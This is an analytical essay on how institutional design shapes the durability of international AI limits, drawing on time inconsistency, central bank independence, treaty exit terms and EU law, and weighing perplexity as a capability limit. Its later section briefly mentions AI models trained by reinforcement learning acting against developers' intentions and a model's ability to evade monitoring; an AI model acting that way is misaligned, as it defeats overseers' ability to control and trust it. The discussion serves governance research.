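# How institutional design shapes time horizons in multinational AI governance bodies

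## What a long time horizon means for an international body

An international body's time horizon is how far ahead its commitments reach and how long they hold in practice. Time horizons have become a pressing issue for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and their successors) because several researchers want states to limit or inspect such models, and a limit that lapsed after a year or two would do little good. No such international limit is in force yet, so most of the evidence comes from older fields such as central banking, arms control and climate policy.

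States could, for example, promise not to train an AI model with more than an agreed amount of compute, the computation used to train or run a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs). Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals with strict limits, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

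In the first year the promise is fairly easy to keep. The governments in office are the ones that feared the technology enough to sign, and their rivals have stopped too. Existing models stay in use, so each state gives up only the next model. Cheating would require thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for.

By the fifth year much of this may have changed. If research continues at its historical rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to about a third of what it was, and cheating gets easier to hide. A state outside the agreement may have bought enough chips to catch up, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats as the typical reason for a signatory to leave. A new government may think the danger smaller or the profits larger. Finke expects states to revise their view of AI risk faster than their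 views in other policy fields, and assumes that a state which broke the limit would lose little besides its reputation. Scher and colleagues would keep their limit for decades if necessary, but they concede that leaders may one day weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) themselves.

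Time inconsistency arises when a state sincerely makes the best promise it can in year one, but by year five keeping that promise is no longer in its interest. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026), a review of 72 articles on long-term climate policy, traces the idea to the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who modeled it formally in 1977. The review adds that the damage starts early. A state that expects its rivals to defect in year five has a reason to hold back in year one, perhaps by hiding some chips from the inspectors, and its rivals can reason the same way.

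### Three meanings and their measures

People use "time horizon" to mean three different things. It helps to separate them because a body may plan for the distant future and still make rules that nobody follows for long.

A body's planning horizon is how far ahead it plans, measured as the number of years to the latest date in its targets, budgets or strategy papers. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aimed to balance greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of this century, so they were planning at least 35 years ahead. But this figure overstates their commitment to the long term. Sprinz and Tørstad report widespread ambiguity over timing, legal status and governance in the net-zero targets that countries, companies and cities have since adopted, and a vague target for 2050 requires very little of today's government.

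Intended duration is how long the members mean their rules to last. A treaty shows this through both its stated term and the minimum time a member must stay before it can lawfully leave. The Paris Agreement has no end date, but a party could leave four years after it took effect, by waiting three years and then giving one year's notice. The United States has used that exit twice, as Finke records. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences, also had no end date, but it ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew.

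Those thirty years are an actual duration, meaning how long the rules lasted. Actual duration is by far the hardest of the three to measure. The crudest method is to check whether the organisation still exists. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015.

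However, an organisation that still exists may not be active. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and classed about 52 per cent as alive and functioning, 10 per cent as essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent as "zombies", which endure without being truly active. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own historical baseline. Outsiders could do the same for an AI body.

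An organisation's work can continue after the organisation itself ends. Dijkstra (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that states had wound up and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over in 21 cases, for instance from the International Refugee Organization to the UN's refugee agency. For this reason, Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, count death, replacement by a successor and integration into another body as separate events.

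For a compute limit, the organisation's survival is only a proxy for whether states keep the rule. One more direct measure is the share of members that meet an obligation when it falls due. Parties to the Paris Agreement owed new emissions plans in February 2025, and 57 out of 194 had submitted them by September, according to UN figures that Finke cites, even though the agreement was in force throughout. With AI, even a high share might be little comfort, since one state that trained one dangerous model could defeat the limit's purpose. A better measure for AI would be the time until the first serious breach to which the other members fail to respond.

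### Long problems and a fast technology

In *Long Problems* (2024), the political scientist Thomas Hale offers a general explanation of why governments handle distant consequences so badly, using climate change as his main case. In an interview with Maertens (2024), *Governing long problems*, he defines long problems as those whose cause and effect span more than one human generation, and names three difficulties they create.

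The early action paradox is that governments have to act before anyone feels the effects, when those effects are uncertain and few people care about them. Milan (2024) quotes Hale's account of the hurdles in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*. A politician who wants to act must first take up an obscure issue that promises no quick win. She must then persuade interest groups to put it above their urgent concerns, force it onto a crowded agenda, and overcome or compensate its opponents. If she succeeds, she has to defend her victory permanently, because the opponents need to win only once.

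Shadow interests are the interests of people who do not exist yet. These people cannot vote or lobby, and depend on living people to guess what they would want.

Institutional lag is the gap that opens when an institution doesn't change with the problem it addresses. Institutions have to be "sticky" to have any effect, but this also makes them slow to adapt. Hale's example is the UN climate regime, whose members have never updated their 1992 definition of industrialised countries.

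Hale counts technology governance among the long-term problems, but AI fits that category only partly. The consequences could be long-lasting, since Scher and colleagues are concerned with human extinction, but the delay between cause and effect, which makes climate change so hard, might be quite short. They cite experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033, with substantially superhuman systems possibly following within months or a few years. Most of the people at risk on that timetable are alive now, and many can vote. Shadow interests therefore explain little here, except for the interests of the generations that extinction would prevent.

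The early action paradox carries over to AI better. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and they want the limit in place before anyone finds out. Finke considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, judging from available surveys, so low salience may be less of an obstacle. Hale's asymmetry between the two sides looks harsher for AI than for the climate. A government that eases its emissions cuts for a year can make up some of the loss later, but once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control the running of models as well as the training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be far more invasive.

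Institutional lag fits AI best, though the technology changes faster than in earlier cases. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI models at around seven months. A ten-year commitment is some seventeen times as long and would outlast many generations of models. Diplomacy is much slower. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and took until 2015 to agree on global long-term targets under it. Notice periods for leaving an agreement can also be long compared with the time it takes to build AI capacity. Builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, and Finke's figures, from an earlier study of 86 international agreements, show that roughly seven in ten require longer notice than that. Under most of them, a rival could build the capacity while a worried member was still waiting to leave.

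This complaint is common in the field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records it in the literature on new international institutions, along with the observation that AI has produced nothing like the unified reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), on AI in robots and other machines, suggests measuring the lag with indicators such as reporting latency and institutional response time, which are roughly how late the authorities learn of a change and how long they then take to act.

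An AI body's purpose may have to last for decades while its technical terms change every few months, so a long time horizon requires some way for members to revise the terms without reopening the purpose. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) made an early case for an AI institution that looks beyond the political agenda of the day. It also noted that most attempts to add a future-minded role to existing governments had failed after a short time.

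Durable institutions also carry risks. A reviewer of Hale's book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review warns that a ministry for the future would sometimes protect its own interests and resist change. Melanie Pill, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, objects that new institutions achieve nothing without political will, and asks what happens if institutions evolve in the wrong direction. Her question applies to a compute limit, because if the members set it in the wrong place, a body that is hard to dislodge will go on enforcing it.

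### Four kinds of body

A supranational body can bind member states without each one's consent, and courts enforce its law. The European Union is the obvious example.

An intergovernmental organisation is a standing organisation that member governments run, with its own staff and budget. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as intergovernmental if it has at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

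A treaty-based body is a regular meeting of the parties to a treaty, usually with a small secretariat. The UN climate conference is one.

An informal forum is a series of meetings or a network with no founding treaty and no binding powers. *Cooperation under autonomy*, which presents a dataset of informal intergovernmental organisations, gives the G20 group of large economies as an example. The AI summits, where governments discuss the technology, are also informal forums. Governments like these forums because they can organise without giving up autonomy, which also means that members make very few commitments they could break.

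Treaties, conferences and standing organizations overlap. States founded the IAEA by treaty, and the European Union rests on treaties that a member may leave, as Britain did. The climate conference has a secretariat and would pass much of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's test. The practical difference is who can act when governments disagree or are not meeting. The parties to a climate treaty decide at their meetings, whereas IAEA inspectors work all year and a European court can rule against a government that objects. Age does not separate the kinds very well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the IAEA at 67 years and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons at 56.

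### Design features that might make a promise last

Bodies of the same kind can differ considerably in design, and six design features affect whether members still keep a promise in year five.

- Delegation: governments hand a decision to an agency that they cannot easily instruct or dismiss, so that the person who faces the temptation gains little by giving in.
- Binding law: a court can rule against a member that breaks the rules, which raises the price of doing so.
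- Exit and expiry terms: a withdrawal clause fixes how, and after what notice, a state may leave, while a finite duration ends the agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it.
- Review and voting rules: these decide whether members can update a limit in time, and under a consensus rule one objector can stop them.
- Permanent staff: officials carry on the work between meetings and have their own reasons to keep the organisation alive.
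- Secure money: an assessed contribution is a payment that membership obliges a state to make, whereas a government can quietly stop a voluntary one.

Scholars of time inconsistency usually recommend delegation as the remedy. Sprinz and Tørstad note that delegation has become standard in central banking but remains much rarer in climate policy, where even the European Union has never created an autonomous regulator.

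The broadest statistical test of such features comes from Debre and Dijkstra, who used a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 to estimate how the risk of ending varied with design and outside pressure. Only the size of the secretariat had a significant effect, and organisations with large staffs died less often. Flexibility in the treaty, including withdrawal and amendment clauses, made no detectable difference, which surprised them because negotiators write those clauses to cope with shocks. The result concerns survival and is not direct evidence of whether members obeyed the rules. Debre and Dijkstra also leave open whether large staffs help organisations survive, because major powers may give large staffs to the organisations they already intend to keep.

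## Independent central banks and what delegation achieves

Governments have taken delegation furthest in central banking. In most rich countries an appointed committee sets interest rates, and ministers have to accept its decisions even when they disagree. Economists have a precise explanation of why a government might want this arrangement, and several decades of data on whether it works.

### The inflation bias

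*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates time inconsistency with a flood plain. A government announces that it will never build flood defences there, hoping that nobody will build houses. If people build anyway, the government's best option is then to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build even though the government meant what it said, because it kept the power to change its mind.

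Their best-known application was inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, developed it into a theory of how governments behave. In a standard textbook version, firms and workers first agree wages for the coming year on the basis of the inflation they expect, πᵉ. The government then chooses actual inflation, π. If prices rise faster than expected, labour turns out cheaper than the two sides had bargained for, firms hire more people, and output rises above its normal level by b(π − πᵉ), where b is the output gained per point of surprise. The government dislikes inflation but would also like output to be k per cent above normal, perhaps because taxes and monopolies hold normal output down, or because an election is near. It chooses π to minimise

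½π² + ½λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

where λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. By this time wages are fixed, so the government treats πᵉ as given. Differentiating with respect to π and setting the result to zero gives

π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0.

The public knows what the government wants and can work out how much inflation it will choose, so it expects that amount. With πᵉ equal to π, there is no surprise inflation, and the equation reduces to π = λbk. Output is at its normal level, the same as it would have been with no inflation.

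With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, if the public believes a promise of zero inflation, the government's best choice is 1.33 per cent, so the public was wrong to believe it. If the public expects 1.33 per cent, the government chooses 1.78. As the public keeps revising its expectation, inflation settles at 2 per cent, the only rate at which the government has nothing to gain from surprising the public. The last column gives the government's loss, calculated from the expression above, so lower is better.

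| Inflation the public expects | What the government does | Actual inflation | Output relative to normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps its promise | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |
| 0% | Breaks its promise | 1.33% | +1.33% | 2.67 |
| 2% | Inflates as expected | 2% | 0% | 6.00 |
| 2% | Holds inflation at zero anyway | 0% | −2% | 9.00 |

The government much prefers the first row to the third. A promise isn't enough to secure it, because the government can switch to the second row once firms and workers have signed their contracts. A government that starts keeping its promises while the public is still sceptical ends up in the fourth row, with a recession.

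In a companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon showed that reputation can partly solve the problem. If the public responds to a broken promise by expecting high inflation the following year, the government must weigh this year's gain against next year's loss. In the example, a government that breaks its promise gains 1.33 this year and loses 2 next year, so it will keep its word if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this one. A government that expects to lose office may not value next year that much. A state that expected a lead in AI to settle its rivalries for good would presumably break its word too, since it would have little further use for its reputation.

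### Rogoff's banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that the government hand the decision to somebody who dislikes inflation more than it does. With a banker whose λ is 0.1, the formula gives inflation of 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4 per cent, and output stays at its normal level. Judged by its own preferences, the government does better by delegating, with a loss of 4.08 compared with 6 when it decides for itself. The loss would be 4 if the government could make a promise that it was unable to break.

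The drawback is that output falls further in bad years. If a shock takes 3 per cent off output after wages are fixed, a government in charge of policy would let inflation rise by one point, which limits the fall in output to 2 per cent. Rogoff's banker would allow only 0.27 points, so output would fall by 2.73 per cent. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker cares more about inflation than society does, but still cares somewhat about output. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, suggested letting the government overrule the bank, but with a penalty large enough that it would do so only in an emergency.

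In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) objected that delegation moves the problem elsewhere. Once firms and workers have signed contracts that assume 0.4 per cent inflation, the government in the example would like 1.47 per cent. If it can dismiss the banker immediately, the public will expect it to, and inflation returns to 2 per cent. Rogoff's scheme is therefore only as good as the obstacles to overruling the banker, most of which are legal.

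### What protects a central bank

The US Federal Reserve has most of the usual protections for central bank independence. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president fills about two seats in four years if no governor leaves early. The president may remove a governor only "for cause". Congress does not control the Fed's budget, so it cannot withhold funding to force rate cuts. Representatives of the privately owned regional banks also help set policy.

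A narrow mandate protects a central bank in a different way. If a bank has one task, a minister has fewer grounds for giving it another, and outsiders can see whether it failed. This protection is weaker for the Fed, because Congress told it to pursue full employment as well as stable prices. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored bank statutes on 16 such features and gave half the total weight to limits on lending to the government. Those limits matter because a government that can order its bank to lend has little need to argue about interest rates.

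American politicians understood the reasoning long before economists wrote it down. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recalls that the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became nearly worthless. Congress realised that it had to "tie its own hands" and placed the power to create money in a separate bank with private directors. Two later national banks had similar independence, but their charters lasted only twenty years, so opponents could end each bank by blocking its renewal, without repealing a law. Congress let the first charter lapse in 1811 and had to create a new bank five years later. Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the second in 1832, partly because he could not control the bank, and the country then went about eighty years without one.

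The Fed has no expiry date, but its independence rests on an ordinary statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out that Congress could at any time repeal the governors' "for cause" protection from removal.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, is governed by EU treaties that no parliament can change alone. The treaties forbid the bank to take instructions from any government and forbid governments to try to influence it. They also make price stability its primary objective but let the bank set the numerical target, which has been 2 per cent inflation since 2021. Changing these terms would require all 27 member states to agree on an amendment and ratify it, so any one of them could block the change. Some technical articles of the bank's statute can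 be amended by a quicker procedure, but the articles on independence cannot.

Members of the ECB's executive board serve a single eight-year term, so they don't have to worry about reappointment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove one early, and only at the request of the bank's own governing bodies. The heads of the national central banks, who also vote on interest rates, serve at least five years and can appeal to the same court if their government dismisses them. In 2018, Latvian authorities barred their governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office during a bribery investigation. The Court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. The protection worked as its drafters intended, although a Latvian court later convicted him of bribery.

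Independence this strong lets the bank make its own decisions, including bad ones. Euro area inflation reached 10.6 per cent in October 2022, after the pandemic and the rise in energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and critics accused the ECB of raising rates too late.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

The classic study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988, using an index of independence from 1 to 4. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had average inflation of about 3 per cent. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6 per cent, and Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5 per cent. Across the sample, inflation was roughly 1.5 percentage points lower for each one-point increase in the index. Growth and unemployment showed no relation to independence, which fits the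 model's implication that governments that keep control of interest rates get more inflation without higher growth or lower unemployment.

But the sample has only 16 countries, and central bank independence was not randomly assigned among them. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen argued that independence and low inflation are both caused by an organised interest group that wants stable prices, which in most countries is the financial sector. He measured the group's strength by whether banks could do every kind of financial business, whether a body other than the central bank supervised them, whether the country was federal, and how fragmented its party system was. This measure predicted both independence and low inflation, and once he controlled for it, legal independence explained little more of the variation in inflation. On this view, Germany had low inflation because powerful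 Germans wanted it, and the Bundesbank's statute had the same cause.

Posen also tested the mechanism. If independence makes promises believable, firms and workers should adjust wages as soon as an independent bank announces lower inflation, so inflation should fall with little lost output. In *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998), he studied 17 rich countries and found that those with more independent banks lost no less output when they brought inflation down. This counts against the view that a law granting independence creates trust by itself.

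Later work supports part of the original finding. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) pooled 59 studies and found clear signs that journals favoured significant results, but also a real effect of independence on inflation after correcting for this. *Central bank independence and inflation revisited* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) examined more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found no general relationship between the two, although one did hold in a minority of countries.

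Better datasets now let researchers compare a country with itself before and after a reform. *Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2016) coded the statutes of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012, and *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli 2024) followed 155 countries over a century and identified 370 reforms of central bank law. *More effective than we thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez 2020) used such data for 118 developing countries and found lower inflation where the law gave the bank more independence, with a stronger effect in more democratic countries. Comparing a country before and after a reform partly addresses Posen's worry, though a country may well reform its bank just when its politics turn against inflation.

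Britain offers a cleaner comparison. On 6 May 1997, a new government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Spiegel (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds and found that investors' long-term inflation forecasts fell by around half a percentage point. The City of London's interests had not changed since the week before, but investors had learned that ministers would no longer set interest rates.

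Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, studied what happens when political pressure on the Fed changes but the law stays constant. He used records of presidents' meetings and calls with Fed officials. These contacts were unusually frequent under Richard Nixon before the 1972 election. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8 per cent in the long run, with no clear gain in output.

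Together, the studies make it likely that delegation lowers inflation somewhat, on average, in countries where governments obey the law. Posen is probably right that it does so more easily where a powerful group wants low inflation. This is a problem for an AI limit, because no group would gain from the limit as directly as creditors gain from stable prices, and the firms that would lose from it are among the richest in the world.

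### Law on paper and pressure in practice

An index of central bank independence based on statutes can be badly wrong about how independent a bank is in practice. Turkey gave its central bank strong legal independence in 2001. In 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, decrees gave the president the power to appoint governors, although the bank's own law still described it as autonomous. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in 2019, Murat Uysal in 2020 and Naci Ağbal in March 2021. Ağbal had served less than five months and was dismissed two days after raising the main rate to 19 per cent. His successor cut it to 14 per cent by the end of the year. Official inflation reached 85 per cent in October 2022.

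For this reason, Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often countries changed their central bank governor. In developing countries, this turnover correlated with inflation, but the legal index did not. Turnover is an imperfect measure, however, because high inflation also makes governments more likely to replace a governor, as Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) found in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?* Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, measured political interference more directly by searching country reports on 118 central banks for accounts of politicians pressuring them. In an average year, about one bank in ten faced such pressure, and good legal protection did not prevent it.

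In August 2025, after months of demanding lower interest rates, President Donald Trump announced that he was firing a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denies the allegations. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reported that Cook maintains the real issue was her refusal to give in to political pressure on interest rates.

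A district court ordered in September 2025 that she stay in office while the case continued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let that order stand by five votes to four. The government had argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause. The majority replied that this would turn the protection into employment at will, and called for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on the governor's work. Otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and a governor who knew this would vote with it in mind.

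The decision rests on the narrower ground that Trump had given Cook neither proper notice of the evidence nor a chance to answer it. It is still undecided whether he can remove her after a fair procedure, and the lower courts have yet to establish the facts. Cook has kept her seat for now, but it took ten months of litigation, which future governors will want to avoid.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down very similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fed is currently the only exception to the new rule that presidents may dismiss the heads of such agencies at will. The majority based the exception on the independence of the first national banks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. An American AI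 regulator modeled on the Fed would have no eighteenth-century precedent, and a president could probably dismiss its head at will. This is an argument for delegating to an international body, whose officials no president appoints, although a president can still withdraw the country from it.

Turkey and the United States both had laws meant to keep central bankers in their jobs. The cases differed because a US court was willing to reinstate a governor and the president complied, and no index of statutes measures either factor.

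### The democratic objection

Jackson's veto was also a democratic complaint. He refused to help "make the rich richer and the potent more powerful", and voters re-elected him. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes up the modern version of this complaint in *Unelected Power* (2018). Central bankers make decisions that can lead people to lose their jobs and homes, yet nobody elected them and their position is designed so that voters cannot remove them. Since 2008 they have also bought enormous amounts of government debt, which raises the price of assets owned mostly by the well-off. In August 2011, while the ECB was deciding whether to support Italian bonds, its president and his designated successor wrote privately to the Italian prime minister to ask for changes to pensions and labour law, a request that the goal of price stability only weakly justifies.

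Tucker's reply is to accept delegation under certain conditions. Legislators should delegate only if they can state the goal clearly, the public's preferences about it are fairly settled, politicians have trouble keeping their promise to pursue it, and the agency has tools that experts expect to work. The agency should not make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about a society's values. Under those conditions, elected politicians choose the goal and the agency pursues it consistently. In Britain, the finance minister sets the inflation target each year, and the governor must write an open letter if inflation misses it by more than a percentage point. In the inflation model, voters also lose little from delegation because it leaves output unchanged.

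This reply works best for banks that a legislature could bring back under its control. It works less well for the ECB, since no electorate can revise the bank's mandate by itself. A democrat would object to the same unanimity rule that makes the ECB such a good commitment device.

An agency that set limits on AI would have trouble with several of Tucker's conditions. It would meet others, since politicians have difficulty keeping a promise to limit AI and most people want to avoid a catastrophe. But how much medical progress to give up for safety is a question of values, and a limit that freezes the current ranking of companies and countries would bring very large gains to some and losses to others. Governments would have to settle these questions in the treaty and leave the agency only the technical work, for which it would need a technical target.

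### Looking for AI's inflation rate

Inflation is a convenient target to hold a central bank to. A statistical office separate from the bank publishes it as a single number every month, and shoppers have a rough idea of it themselves. The bank can move inflation within a couple of years. A miss of one point does limited harm, and the bank can correct it.

The nearest candidate for AI appeared in late 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, teaches the model to predict the next fragment of a text. The model's loss in pretraining is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of that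 loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment as someone calling a coin toss.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. That loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the losses are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next jump in abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks advances in pretraining itself are conceivable as early as 2027. He wants companies to agree not to cross a limit until they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

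On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made it company policy to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as set out in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They regard perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

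The proposal sets a target but has no equivalent of Rogoff's independent central banker. Each company would measure itself, and the people deciding whether to cross the line would be those with the most to gain from crossing it. Altman and Brockman report that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which suggests that a company can sometimes restrain itself. But they also want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which is a reason to doubt that such restraint would last without those rules.

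Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining, particularly through reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for good answers. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, while GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that such gaps are a reason to watch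 how much of the work of building new models AI does itself, and how well people can monitor that work.

Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025, including the whole shift to models that reason step by step.

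The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond. Companies could change their training methods to report a worse loss without making the model less capable, with almost no disadvantage to themselves. If the limit applied only to pretraining, they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

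In the 1970s and 1980s, several central banks targeted the money supply, which they could measure quickly and which had moved with inflation in the past. Once they did, banks and their customers shifted funds into accounts outside the definition, and the relationship with inflation broke down. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Perplexity looks much more like the money supply than like inflation, because it comes early in the process and has so far moved with the outcome people care about. Central banks eventually targeted inflation directly instead, but no comparable index yet measures the danger of an AI model.

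Even so, perplexity has one advantage over compute, which is that it falls whether a model improves through more chips or through better training methods. A limit on compute gets looser every year as those methods improve. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

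Some of the objections also have practical answers. Companies' scores are not currently comparable, because each company tests on its own code and their models split text into fragments differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a common test. Their example of cheating is a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones would require reading the training code and data, and perhaps retraining a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Kaplan likewise mentions evaluators who work inside the companies. It also matters who controls the measurement. After Argentina's government took control of the statistics office in 2007, official inflation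 was for years less than half of what private economists estimated.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal on balance, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry less about cheating than about what they call overhang. Under a perplexity limit, companies would go on discovering better training methods that they were not allowed to use at full strength. If a company broke the limit, or thieves stole the methods, capabilities could jump to nearly where they would have been without the limit. In the inflation model, this amounts to a k that grows every year. The gain from breaking a believed promise rises with the square of k, so doubling k from 4 to 8 raises the gain from 1.33 to 5.33. A penalty large enough in year one could be far too small by year five. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods, although this research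 would be much harder to inspect than a data centre.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure, alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would catch o3, but the four measures could conflict, and someone would have to decide which one counts. The Fed has this problem with only two goals, and its committee uses its judgement to settle it. A treaty could instead set a limit for each measure in advance and require a training run to stop if it crosses any of them. This rule is crude and would sometimes stop a harmless model, but it would leave the agency less to decide and its members less to argue about.

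## European Union law and how easily it is postponed

A central bank can resist ministers because they cannot easily instruct or dismiss the people who decide. The European Union (EU) instead protects most of its commitments by making them law that national courts must apply, even against their own governments. A government that later regrets an EU rule can do very little about it alone, but a majority of governments can change it within months, as they did with the EU's AI Act in July 2026.

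### How EU law binds a government

The European Commission, the Union's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, negotiate and adopt most laws jointly, as the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* describes the Council's voting rule as a double majority: at least 15 of the 27 states must vote in favour, and they must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. About 80 per cent of EU legislation passes this way, so governments regularly have to obey laws they voted against.

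Some of these laws, called regulations, apply in every member state without any national legislation, as the AI Act does. Others, called directives, require each state to pass its own law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1964 that EU law overrides national law, in the case of Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer who had refused to pay an electricity bill. An ordinary judge in any member state must therefore set aside a domestic statute that conflicts with EU law.

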